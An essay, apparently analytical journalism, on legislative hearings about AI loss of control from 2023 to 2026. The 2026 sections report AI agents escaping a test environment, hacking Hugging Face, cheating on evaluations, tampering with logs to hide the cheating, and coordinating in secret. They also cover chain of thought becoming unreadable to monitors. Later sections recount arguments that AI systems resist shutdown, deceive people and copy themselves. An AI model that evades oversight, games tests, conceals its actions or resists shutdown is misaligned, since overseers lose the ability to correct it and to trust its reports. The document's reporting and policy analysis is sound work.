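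Exempting small companies, as Altman proposed, does not remove the problem, because the strict rules would still apply to the few companies that hold the American lead. The rules that slow those companies least may also do the least about loss of control. Limits on release, for example, do not cover a model that escapes during training. A rule that dealt with that danger would have to apply to the research itself, and delaying research would reduce the American lead.

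Senators mostly asserted that China would not slow down. Nobody in the 2023 hearings produced evidence about what the Chinese government would accept in return for American restraint. Coons's complaint suggests that Beijing is willing to regulate its developers, since it requires them to reinforce the party's values, which is presumably a burden. The purpose of that rule is political control rather than safety, but a government so concerned with control has a strong reason to fear a machine that nobody controls. Blumenthal mentioned in July that China "apparently agrees" that AI should not govern the use of nuclear weapons. That is a small concession, since no sensible government would want to give up that decision, but it shows that agreement on some limits is possible.

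Cohen's comparison with a deadly button on Mars assumed that every country understood the danger. Even if the United States and China both did, each would need a way to check what the other was doing. Without one, a government that feared superintelligence might still build it because it worried that the other was cheating.

The United States can also influence how fast China moves. Altman and Amodei both pointed to chips as a source of American power. American companies can unintentionally help China if they develop powerful models and fail to protect them. If their security is as weak as Saunders said OpenAI's had been, some of the research they do to stay ahead will also advance China's work.

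At the New York City Council's hearing in October 2026, AI alignment researcher Alex Turner answered the claim about a Chinese lead by saying that misaligned AI is itself an adversary. If an American company is first to build a system that works against human control, the United States has created another adversary instead of beating the one it had, and the new one is on American territory, perhaps with access to American networks.

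Turner's reply shows that the argument from competition depends on the developer of the most powerful system being able to control it. A Chinese lead is clearly worse than an American one if each government controls its AI and one of them is a dictatorship, but the developer's nationality matters much less if neither government can control what it builds.

A Chinese lead could still be harmful, because no one knows whether the first very powerful systems will be controllable. Someone who thinks control will probably succeed can accept everything Turner said about misaligned AI and still care a great deal about who wins. Turner's concern can also support the argument for competition, because if China would be more careless, the danger of losing control is a reason to want the United States in front.

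That version of the argument only works if American developers are more careful than Chinese ones and use their lead to be careful. It supports something like Amodei's breathing room, but not removing restraints to go faster, because taking the same risks before a rival does makes a country no safer.

### Tighter controls on chips

Clark cited rivalry with China as a reason for regulation when he asked the House select committee for tighter controls on chip exports. In the Commerce Committee a few weeks earlier, that rivalry had been a reason to leave the industry alone. The difference arises because a safety test delays an American company's product, whereas an export control keeps the product from a competitor.

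Such controls restrict American companies too, and Nvidia has more to lose than most because it sells the chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee in private on 3 December 2025, so no public recording exists of what he told them. In 2023, the company's chief scientist, Dally, told Blumenthal's subcommittee in public that no country controlled a chokepoint in AI development. Seven weeks earlier, Amodei had told the same senators that chips and the equipment to make them were the bottlenecks. Amodei had a commercial interest too, because Anthropic buys chips and would benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer.

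Export controls usually require a company to get a government licence before it sells a restricted chip abroad. Competition with China can thus justify prior approval for chip sales to Chinese customers, though Altman called that kind of approval disastrous for models. Chip controls cannot stop an American company from training a dangerous model in the United States. They may give that company more time to make the model safe, but the company could also use the time to build a more powerful one.

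## Hearings in 2026, after AI agents broke into real systems

Congress had spent the previous year discussing AI mostly as a race with China. At a roundtable on 16 April 2026, members of a House Oversight subcommittee described their own fears about the technology, most of which had little to do with machines escaping control. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reports that William Timmons asked about fake pornographic images of real people and James Walkinshaw worried that federal workers were giving sensitive data to chatbots. Min feared "a revolution on our hands" once voters felt the effects of AI. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had no faith that Congress would set sensible limits.

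John McGuire came closer to the loss-of-control argument. He was concerned that an AI system might judge a lethal action immoral and stop American forces from taking it. Such a system would be overriding its operators' judgement, although McGuire's concern was that it would be too scrupulous.

Eli Crane, a former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, said, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but he wanted the government to fund safety research because people needed to know much more about how the models work. It is hard to see where his confidence came from if they know so little. Mark Beall had told another House committee in 2025 that both countries could lose a race to superintelligence. This time he warned that the United States could lose its competitive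 edge.

Seven weeks later, a House subcommittee on cybersecurity held a hearing on the latest models. In his opening statement, its chair, Andy Ogles, talked about systems that find unknown software flaws by themselves and about the spread of Chinese models, and he was worried about who would have these systems (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

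### Calls for open hearings

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed three break-ins by its own models, which it had failed to notice for months.

Senator Maria Cantwell raised the OpenAI incident on 30 July, at a hearing about AI and telecommunications. She then immediately turned to biological weapons and "malign actors", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. Her witness, Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University, wanted government biologists and nuclear experts to help test models before release. Those experts could find out what a model would help a terrorist do. But the July break-in happened during a test, so a rule requiring tests before release would not have prevented it.

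On 10 August, nineteen House Democrats wrote to the Speaker, Mike Johnson, urging him to schedule open hearings immediately (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). They called the break-ins a possible "canary in the coal mine" and also warned of mass unemployment. They wanted the heads of the largest AI companies to answer questions under oath, and the public to hear from independent experts. The Democrats could not schedule the hearings themselves because the majority party controls the House's committees.

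House members also had trouble getting documents. They asked OpenAI for its internal incident logs by 24 August, and the company provided some of them a week after the deadline, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had let outside researchers investigate, but Casar complained that they were "hand-picked investigators" with six days of supervised access.

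The pressure grew on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months and wrote that AI developers sincerely think AI might wipe out humanity this decade. Dozens of members of Congress called for action, but Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that the House was due to sit for only four more days before the November elections. One anonymous senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. That criticism is about the people who make such predictions and does not address Coxon's reasons.

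Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reports that three people were due to speak for an hour: Geoffrey Hinton; Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for caution about AI; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in and could tell senators what the agents had done. Nobody from the leading AI companies was on the list. Because the briefing was private, the public could not see how senators responded.

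### The Senate hearing of 30 September

Senator Hawley, who now chaired a Homeland Security subcommittee that mainly covers disaster management, had already sent OpenAI 16 questions about the incident. He held an open hearing on 30 September. The witnesses' written testimony is on the official page, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026).

Hawley said that he had invited Sam Altman, who declined. OpenAI replied that the invitation had arrived only the Friday before, and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Five days is short notice for a chief executive, but senators might reasonably have wanted to ask Altman about a warning he had given the UN Security Council a week before the hearing. He had said that people could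 "lose control of the future to AI", according to The New Republic's *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is “Risk to Humanity as a Whole”*.

Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gave the most detailed account of the July incident. He testified under oath that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a test of their hacking skills. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days hiding this, partly by trying to interfere with logs and disguise how they had completed their tasks. Painter called the break-in "just an offshoot" of that larger effort (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

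The concealment is better evidence for the third step of the loss-of-control argument than anything senators had heard in 2023 or 2024. An agent pursuing a high score has a reason to hide its cheating from supervisors, who would correct it. Nobody had to give the agents a wish to survive or a dislike of people for this to happen. But hiding a trick is much less extreme than fighting a shutdown, and the hacking itself is less surprising because the agents were taking a hacking test.

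Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo Research, said that capable, misaligned agents could in future conceal their goals "to avoid being caught or shut down" (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). He wanted independent researchers to have the same access as employees throughout a model's development, and developers to keep models' chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem, readable to people.

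That second safeguard may already be failing. Senator Ruben Gallego asked how long it would be before AI communicated in a form that people could not clearly interpret, and Hobbhahn said, "Minus 12 months." A year earlier, researchers had seen an OpenAI model reason in text that was not entirely English and that they could not fully understand. Hobbhahn said that one could train another model to translate, but that this would be "a very brittle solution" because the translator might be wrong, or misaligned too. Painter raised a related worry, that agents now do so much so quickly that companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

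Hawley said he was unsure that AI would lead to extinction. He cared more about who would pay if an agent shut down a hospital or a bank, and he planned a bill to make developers liable for reckless design. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said existing law might not be enough, because criminal hacking laws usually require proof that someone intended the act, which is hard to get when an agent acted without being told to. He proposed strict liability, which would make developers pay for serious injuries or deaths without proof of fault.

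Liability could still reduce the risk of a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue. An agent would have to get past the same containment to break into a hospital as to escape permanently, so a company that fears paying for a break-in has a reason to build defences that also guard against an escape. But a company pays only after something has gone wrong, and the first serious escape might be irreversible.

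Republican senators mostly returned to the subject of China. Gallego doubted that a government which tightly restricts the internet would "allow AI rogue agents to go crazy" in its own economy. His argument was better than most about China because it gave a reason Beijing might accept limits in its own interest. Senator Blumenthal mocked the voluntary commitments that AI companies had signed at the White House the day before. President Trump had called them "morally binding", and Blumenthal said the companies could simply stop being morally bound.

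### Witnesses before the New York City Council

On 5 October, representatives of AI companies answered questions in public and under oath before the New York City Council. This was much of what the House Democrats had asked for in August, though none of the representatives was a chief executive. According to Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*, all 51 council members were called to the hearing, the first of its kind since 2022. They were considering a package of AI bills from the council's speaker, Julie Menin.

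Meta agreed to attend in late September. Menin said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did not appear, although the city had subpoenaed SpaceX. Musk was among the executives who had said in September that AI development needed to slow down.

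Coxon, who testified voluntarily, said that "on the current path" he thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", and that "it could end in human extinction". He therefore put the chance of losing control above 50 percent, but said only that extinction was possible. His estimate assumes that companies carry on as they are, and he wanted them to slow down.

"We do not know how to control any AI system yet," he said, according to OhmyNews' *AI 인류 장악 확률 33%"... 이조차 낙관적이라는 연구원의 증언*. He explained that developers grow a system more than they build it and do not understand its drives. He then argued that AI would soon be able to do AI research by itself. Companies had aimed for an automated researcher in about 2027 or 2028, and once they had one, he said, people would be much further removed from the work than they already were.

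Coxon relied on speed to connect not understanding a system with losing control of it. If AI systems design their successors, people have less time to notice a bad goal and are less able to recognise one. People could plausibly lose control this way without any dramatic resistance, so the argument does not need Cohen's bear. But "more likely than not" then depends on forecasts that automated research will arrive soon and that methods for checking AI will not improve along with it. Automated researchers could in principle work on safety too, although someone would have to check that work.

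Nobody could confirm Coxon's estimate for humanity, but as a former Anthropic employee he could speak with more authority about current practice. He said that AI now wrote most of the code at these companies, "And people do not check it that carefully anymore." He had spent the end of his time at Anthropic trying to automate his own job. Anthropic could confirm or dispute his claim about checking by showing how often its staff review code.

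Other insiders gave different figures. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, had written in September that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10 percent, according to The Business Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. The estimates cover different events and periods, so they do not contradict one another, but a council member could not usefully combine them. They are most useful as evidence that people who know the technology well take the danger seriously.

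### Kokotajlo's requests and Turner's account

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI in 2024, testified remotely under subpoena. He was more interested in whether a company would know that its safety work had failed than in a number. He said that the field was "more like psychology than engineering", because developers train systems and do not really design them. As a result, he said, a company in a hurry might believe it had solved a problem when it had "just applied some duct tape that will fall off later".

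His example was the July incident. The agents had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations", he said, but still coordinated in secret, and OpenAI took days to find out. Cohen had warned British MPs in 2023 that a batch of tests would not help much against a system that hides its plans. The agents may have hidden their plans during the alignment tests, or the tests may have failed to detect the problem because they examined agents one at a time, when the trouble came from a group.

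Kokotajlo asked the council for more transparency and a slower pace. He had given the Senate the details five days earlier, when he asked Congress to make companies disclose three things to outsiders:

- logs of incidents involving their AI systems
- how much of their computing power goes to research on alignment and control
- information that would help people measure and predict how capable the systems are becoming

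He also suggested requiring companies to put fewer resources into improving their models. Disclosure alone would not make any system safer, but it fits his diagnosis because outsiders with less to lose are more likely to notice the duct tape. The computing figure would be the easiest to manipulate, since a company could apply the label "alignment research" to work that makes a model more useful.

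Some of Kokotajlo's evidence was second-hand. He said he had seen the race towards superintelligence while at OpenAI and still heard about it from friends there and at Anthropic. He also read out an account by a current OpenAI researcher, who said they barely looked at raw code any more. This account supports Coxon's evidence, which came from another company, but the council could not question the researcher.

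Turner told the council that Google was negotiating a contract with the Pentagon that contained "no restrictions against killer robots or mass spying". He said he sent Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of proposed contract language and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two policy executives, Allan Dafoe and Owen Larter, who had not finished evaluating them when Google signed the contract. Larter represented the company before MPs in London eight days after Turner's testimony.

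This account concerns how people use AI, and a perfectly obedient system would have made Turner's fear about the contract worse. It also gives some reason to doubt the argument that careful staff will keep a company careful, because Turner's proposals reached the laboratory's leaders and the company went ahead while its experts were still reading them.

### Menin's question and Dwyer's answer

Menin first asked each company to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said, "I don't know". She did not think it mattered whether the chance of a catastrophe was 1, 10 or 20 percent, because "None of these levels is remotely acceptable." She said OpenAI should not train a model unless it could make "an extremely strong case" that people could keep the model under control.

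Menin called this "flippant at best", according to the Associated Press report that KSAT carried. Dwyer replied that the percentage did not matter and said, "What matters is the commitment to safety".

The first answer deserved more credit than Menin gave it. If the right decision is the same at 1 percent and at 20 percent, a company can make it without knowing which figure is correct. Any number Dwyer offered would also have been a guess. Russell had told the Senate in 2023 that AI researchers were nowhere near being able to calculate risks as nuclear engineers do. A made-up figure of 0.1 percent might have answered the question but misled the council.

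However, Dwyer still needs some numbers. Calling a 1 percent risk unacceptable sets a limit, and a company that keeps training models must believe that the risk from each one falls below it. An "extremely strong case" that people can keep a model under control is a claim that the chance of losing control is very small. OpenAI may be unable to give an exact figure, but by Dwyer's standard it needs to be able to say that the chance is far below 1 percent and explain why.

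OpenAI probably had not met this standard with GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release it cancelled partly over poor alignment. Either it trained the model without the strong case that Dwyer described, or it made a case that turned out to be wrong. The standard is also hard to meet in principle, because the best evidence about a model comes from testing it, which nobody can do before the model is trained.

The size of the risk also matters to a government. A council deciding whether to require outside approval of AI systems, at some cost to the city's businesses, would have reason to act faster if the risk were 20 percent than if it were 1 percent. Menin was therefore right to want more than an assurance, but her question was vague. She did not say what counted as a catastrophe or over what period, and "quantify the risk" could have meant how likely a disaster was or how many people it would kill.

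Dwyer's second answer deserved Menin's criticism more than the first because it was a commitment, which nobody can inspect. The council could have asked to see the "extremely strong case" that the first answer claimed for OpenAI's latest model. After hearing all four companies, Menin concluded that none could "quantify the risk of something cataclysmic happening" and called their answers "troubling at best".

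She also asked about an interview published the day before, in which Altman had said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI, Dugan reported for The Wall Street Journal. Dwyer said that some risks were clearly unacceptable but that getting the technology to as many people as possible was important. A person can hold both views by accepting small harms but not catastrophes. The difficult cases are incidents such as the one in July, which did limited damage but might have been a step towards something worse.

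### The limits of the oath

Council members asked Dwyer about researchers whom OpenAI had fired, allegedly for sharing information about rogue agents. She said she had not been involved and did not know whether this was the reason. Her answer may well be true. An oath requires witnesses to tell the truth only about what they know, and a company that chooses its own representative can send someone who knows little about its most awkward decisions. The fired researchers or the manager who dismissed them would have been better witnesses on this question.

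Menin also got no clear answer when she asked who would be legally responsible if an AI model caused deaths or serious financial harm. Alice Friend of Google answered that "if it's illegal without AI, it's still illegal with AI". But Ohm had told the Senate five days earlier that a law that punishes intentional hacking may not cover a case in which no person intended anything.

The companies were more positive about regulation in general. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, welcomed "smart regulation" and said cities and states had a part to play. The council's proposals included outside approval for AI systems used in the city, a share of fines for whistleblowers and a "kill switch" run by the city. Coxon thought a kill switch might help in the short term but would not ensure safety in the long term, according to Al Bayan's *باحث سابق في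 «أوبن إيه آي» و«أنثروبيك»*. A city-run switch would be especially limited, because New York could order a service to stop within the city while the same model kept running in a data centre in another state.

### What the chief executives wrote in November

On 30 November, eight weeks after the New York hearing, Altman and Dario Amodei published proposals more specific than the answers Menin had received. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They argued that even a perfectly aligned system "may also be beyond our control" if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

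This goes further than the usual loss-of-control argument, which assumes the system is misaligned. If people might be unable to control such a system even after aligning it perfectly, then nobody can make an extremely strong case that it will stay under control, and by the standard in Dwyer's testimony, OpenAI should not train it. Any limit on capability would also face the measurement problem that Altman's licensing threshold faced in 2023.

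Amodei made specific proposals for the "smart regulation" that Graham had welcomed. He wanted Congress to require risk assessments and outside evaluators inside AI companies, and to let the government halt the development of a model too powerful to contain easily. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. The wait would address the danger Coxon had described to the council, that AI would improve itself faster than people could follow, by giving people time to examine each model before companies used it to train the next. They would still need a reliable way to examine it.

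Amodei called Anthropic's own six-week delay "very substantial." American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waits alone gives up most of its lead. His remark helps explain why he wanted a law and suggests how much he thought a company could do voluntarily.

Neither chief executive wrote under oath, but an oath would have added little to proposals and forecasts. It mattered more that nobody could question them in the essays. Menin could press Dwyer when the first answer did not satisfy her, but readers could not ask Altman who would decide that a system had become too capable, or Amodei what evidence would justify a halt.

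Members of Congress may soon be able to ask them those questions. Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the November elections, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. That is short of the 290 and 67 votes needed to override a presidential veto, so a strong AI law would still be difficult to pass. But committees can summon witnesses without the president's consent, and the House Democrats who asked Johnson for hearings in August will be in the majority from January 2027.

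## What witnesses wrote and what they said aloud

Any chief executive who testifies before the new Congress in 2027 will probably give two statements, a written one and a much shorter spoken one. At the Senate hearings of May and July 2023, witnesses made some of their most important arguments and boldest proposals only in writing, but they gave some warnings more strongly aloud.

### How much of the text senators heard

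The word counts below are approximate and leave out references and biographies. The last two columns show how much of each statement describes a catastrophe or how one might happen, not counting remedies. Another reader would classify the text slightly differently.

| Witness | Words spoken | Words written | Catastrophe, spoken | Catastrophe, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | 680 | 4,200 | None | Under 3 percent |
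| Amodei | 840 | 2,500 | About 25 percent | Nearly 30 percent |
| Bengio | 610 | 4,900 | Over 20 percent | About 25 percent |
| Russell | 680 | 7,800 | About 25 percent | About 13 percent |

Russell's text would have taken most of an hour to read aloud, so he must have left out a lot for lack of time. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, covered about seventy years of AI history and remarked that there were far more regulations for sandwiches than for AI.

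When Amodei spoke to the senators, he reduced what he had written about losing control of AI to one clause about models that might threaten humanity. The subject takes up about a tenth of *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023). He wrote there that such risks were "at least potentially real", but that their "abstract and distant nature" made them hard to approach through policy, and he preferred to work on nearer dangers that could serve as practice. The senators never heard this reason for leaving most of the subject out, and it is open to question. Learning to test models for dangerous knowledge is useful practice, but blocking answers about viruses does little to prepare anyone for a system that hides its aims.

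Marcus spoke for about 860 words, the most of the five, and described no catastrophe on the scale of mass deaths. The nearest he came was a warning that Auto-GPT, a program that let GPT-4 act on the internet, could have "drastic" consequences for security. His prepared statement takes up seven pages of the official print, and he drew on it during questions. When Hawley asked about the manipulation of voters, Marcus referred him to two articles in the appendix on how chatbots change people's opinions, and said that one had not yet been peer reviewed. This is perhaps the best use of a written statement, since the witness can be brief and still let senators check the evidence.

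### Altman's two statements

In his written testimony, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) stated near the start that OpenAI existed to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. He did not use the term AGI in his spoken opening. One sentence that appears in both versions says in writing that OpenAI's charter commits it to spreading "the benefits of AGI" and to the "long term safety" of AI systems. When he spoke, Altman said "the benefits of AI" and left out "long term".

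Those changes saved almost no time. The most likely reason is that the term "AGI" needs explaining, unlike "AI". But the changes also meant that a listener could miss that OpenAI was trying to build something much more capable than ChatGPT.

Altman's written testimony did not disclose fears that he had left out of his spoken testimony. It presents AGI as a mission and barely as a danger, and it mentions neither extinction nor superintelligence. A senator who read all of it would not have learned why Altman was afraid when he wrote his 2015 blog post. By May 2025, he was mentioning AGI in his opening lines, though he called it "a weakly defined term" (Altman, 2025, *Testimony of Sam Altman*).

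Altman's written testimony contains one strong hint of concern about AI systems escaping control. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI had arranged for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, to make a "preliminary" evaluation of the model's ability to carry out "certain autonomous actions". Altman did not give the results or explain the reason for the evaluation. The reason appears in Amodei's written testimony from ten weeks later, which named the Center as an organisation trying to develop tests of whether AI systems could escape control. In his spoken opening, Altman mentioned only "dangerous capability testing". When he later suggested to Kennedy a test of whether a model could copy itself out of its developer's computers, the senators could not have known from his speech that outsiders had already examined GPT-4 with a related worry in mind.

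The two versions also differ on licensing. In his spoken opening, Altman said the government "might consider" a combination of "licensing and testing requirements" for models above a threshold. In writing, he said it "should consider" a combination of "licensing or registration requirements", with incentives for companies to comply. The spoken wording is more tentative, but the proposal is stronger because it drops the option of registration. Registration would only let the government know who is building a powerful model, whereas licensing would let it refuse permission. Altman had also called for internal and external tests in the preceding sentence of the written text, where he asked companies to publish the results. He did not mention publication in his spoken opening.

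Altman had offered a milder alternative in writing from the start, so his coolness towards government approval in 2025 was slightly less of a reversal than it appears from the 2023 video. It was still a reversal, because he had plainly told Graham under oath that an agency should be able to issue and revoke licences.

Altman's spoken claims about OpenAI's own conduct went further than his written testimony. He wrote that the company "engages external experts for feedback" before a release, but said aloud that those experts provide "detailed reviews and independent audits". An audit suggests an outsider with full access and a standard to check against, and the only outside evaluation named in the text is described there as preliminary. He also wrote that GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than OpenAI's previous model to respond to requests for forbidden content. Aloud, he said it was better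 at refusing harmful requests than "any other widely deployed model of similar capability". The text gives no evidence for this claim about competitors, and restricting it to models "of similar capability" leaves very few to compare with GPT-4.

The difference over audits is the closest any of the statements comes to a flat contradiction, and it concerns a fact about the company that its chief executive should have known.

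Altman was more optimistic about jobs in person than in his written testimony. He wrote that he expected AI to displace some workers and that OpenAI was paying for research into policies such as better unemployment insurance. His spoken opening left out job losses and promised "fantastic jobs in the future". When Blumenthal questioned him a few minutes later, he conceded that GPT-4 would eliminate some jobs entirely.

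OpenAI's web page marks the text as submitted on 22 June 2023, five weeks after the hearing. That date almost certainly belongs to *Questions for the Record* (Altman, 2023), rather than to a revision of the testimony. Altman sent the committee these answers to senators' written questions on 22 June, and OpenAI's page links to them at the bottom. The testimony itself mentions a meeting with the President "earlier this month" and cites web pages that its writers consulted on 14 and 15 May.

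The committee's copy of the written testimony bears the date of the hearing. Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress, later quoted the testimony in a letter to Altman. The passage they quoted, about testing before release, matches the version on OpenAI's page except for a cut, which they marked.

### The missing step was in writing

Both professors who testified in July had explained in writing why a machine would resist correction, which is the step the loss-of-control argument depends on most. Neither included this explanation in his spoken opening.

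Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, explained that a system must keep running to achieve some goals, which in effect gives it the aim of surviving. A developer might build this aim in deliberately, or it might arise by itself because the system concludes that it cannot achieve its goal if somebody turns it off. If a person then tries to turn it off, "a conflict may ensue". Bengio added that this might sound like science fiction but was "sound and real computer science".

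Bengio also took up the common objection that a program on a computer cannot hurt anyone. He imagined a superhuman AI with internet access and a bank account, and asked whether it would be impossible for it to copy itself to other machines, earn money by fraud or trading, and pay people to do things for it. Asking questions in this way shifts the burden of proof to the sceptic, who must show that none of these things is possible. That is fair if one grants his premise that the AI is superhuman, but many sceptics would dispute it.

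Russell wrote that intelligent systems can "preempt human interference", acquire resources and deceive people about their intentions, all to reach whatever objective they have.

Lack of time is a poor explanation for these omissions. Bengio's spoken statement was the shortest of the five, and Amodei's was over 200 words longer. The sentence in which Bengio's imagined system decides that it must stay on is only about 20 words long. He thanked several people for comments on the text, including Michael Cohen, evidently the researcher who had explained the same idea to British MPs with a bear and a bag of treats. Bengio may have thought that a brief version would sound absurd and that a full one would take up too much of the speech. He said instead that a system might develop strategies "misaligned with our values and norms", which avoided ridicule but did not explain the idea.

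Senator Blumenthal, at least, had read the witnesses' written testimony. He said so in his opening remarks, and several of his phrases can be traced to it. His list of what drives progress, "the quantity of chips, the speed of chips, the effectiveness of algorithms", follows Amodei's. His description of a device "programmed to resist any turning off" seems to come from Bengio's explanation, but it leaves out the half in which the goal of surviving emerges by itself.

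Something similar happened to a story in Russell's written testimony. In a speech in September 1933, the physicist Lord Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, after reading about the speech, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell told the story to show that a dangerous invention can arrive much sooner than experts expect, so it is better to prepare too early than too late. He left it out of his spoken testimony, but Blumenthal quoted Rutherford's remark as soon as the questions began. Blumenthal then cited the Manhattan Project and the moon landing to make a more encouraging point, that the country could deal with such dangers because Americans "know how to do big things".

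### Proposals that became milder

Amodei, who heads an AI company, wrote that strict safety standards might slow AI development considerably, and that this "may be a necessary outcome". He hoped that companies would instead compete to meet the standards. He did not say in his spoken opening that a slowdown might be necessary. He said that balancing risks and benefits would be difficult and that the country could rise to the challenge. When Blumenthal said later in the hearing that he did not expect a pause, he already had Amodei's written testimony, which accepted that safety might require a large slowdown.

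Amodei's testing plan was also weaker in his spoken testimony, where he said only that models should have to pass tests before public release. His written testimony added tests at regular checkpoints in the training of powerful models, so that developers could deal with a danger "before training progresses too far". Some of these tests would measure whether a system could escape control. Testing during training answers much of the complaint that tests before release come too late, but not Cohen's objection about systems that hide their plans.

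Bengio softened his proposals the most when he spoke. He asked for licences that would "restrict AI systems with unacceptable levels of risk". In his written testimony, he wanted governments to restrict or prohibit dangerous systems "with criminal law" and to ban powerful systems that were not "convincingly safe". He also suggested strict requirements or bans on developing highly advanced AI with methods that might give it goals of its own, until there was clear evidence of safety. His example was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

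That suggestion could have affected the whole industry. As Russell wrote, the last stage of ChatGPT's training was a form of reinforcement learning, in which the system learned from people's rankings of its answers. Bengio was writing about much more advanced systems, but a ban on using reinforcement learning in them might have covered ChatGPT's successors.

He probably had good tactical reasons for keeping quiet about it. Talk of bans and criminal law could have alarmed senators, and five minutes was too short to defend such proposals. But as a result, the public heard a respected scientist ask for licences and audits, which companies also said they wanted, and did not hear the part of his plan that those companies would have fought.

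Russell left an important detail out when he described his kill switch aloud. His written proposal would require companies to provide a "demonstrably effective" way to shut down a system and all its copies, so he had recognized that a switch might not reach the copies. He did not explain how to solve this problem, and a company that took the rule seriously might be unable to release anything.

### Warnings that became firmer

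Amodei's main warning was stronger in speech than in writing. He wrote that AI might supply all the missing pieces for a biological weapon within two to three years "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". He left this condition out of his opening statement, though he mentioned restraints near the end of the hearing. He also wrote that AI could give more people "the technical capability" for a large attack, but aloud he spoke of AI "enabling many more actors to carry out" such attacks. The spoken claim is stronger because most people who could do terrible things never try.

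He called his forecast "a straightforward extrapolation" in both his written and spoken testimony, but only the written version includes the numbers behind his view of the pace of progress. He wrote that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold each year, that chips doubled in speed every one to two years, and that training methods doubled in efficiency roughly every year. Multiplying the three rates gives combined growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or about 30 to 8,000 times over two to three years.

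Senators who heard "straightforward" might not have guessed how wide the range was. The text also doesn't connect these multiples to biology, because it doesn't establish how much more computing a model would need before it could guide someone through the hardest part of making a virus. The forecast may have been reasonable, but it relied much more on the judgement of Anthropic and its experts than on arithmetic.

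Russell left out several qualifications when he spoke. In the passage he quoted in writing, Turing began with "It seems probable" and expected machines to take control "at some stage". Russell's spoken paraphrase had neither phrase. He wrote of aliens announcing that they would arrive in 50 years, but aloud he called their arrival "impending". He also wrote that "theoretical analysis and simulations" suggested that social media algorithms manipulate people, and that researchers could not run the experiments needed to check. Aloud, he stated the manipulation as fact, though another passage of his written testimony is equally direct.

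The most important omission was his doubt about how close AGI was. He told senators that many researchers saw it on the horizon and that progress was rapid. He had written that more data and computing power alone were unlikely to produce it, that it still required several conceptual breakthroughs, and that nobody could easily predict when they would come. He had also admitted that nobody knew how to write a safety rule that would prohibit only the systems that threaten humanity's existence. Both admissions would have helped senators who were about to draft a law.

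Russell is more convincing in writing on one point, his estimate that AGI was worth $14 quadrillion. The figure sounded extravagant at the hearing, where he did not explain it. In his written testimony, he started from a tenfold rise in world output, enough to give everyone on Earth a respectable standard of living, and took the present value of the gain. If the world produces about $100 trillion a year, the gain would be $900 trillion a year, and $14 quadrillion is about 16 years of it. If one accepts the tenfold rise, that is a sensible order of magnitude for a present value, which counts distant gains for less than near ones.

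Bengio made a firmer request for money aloud than in writing. His text compared the effort needed with the space program and nuclear technologies but gave no figure. In the room, he asked the world to spend at least as much on safeguards as on making AI more capable. A version of the speech on his website includes the comparison with space exploration and nuclear fusion but not the request for equal spending, so anyone who quotes it as his testimony will miss his strongest request for funding.

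### Answers after the hearing

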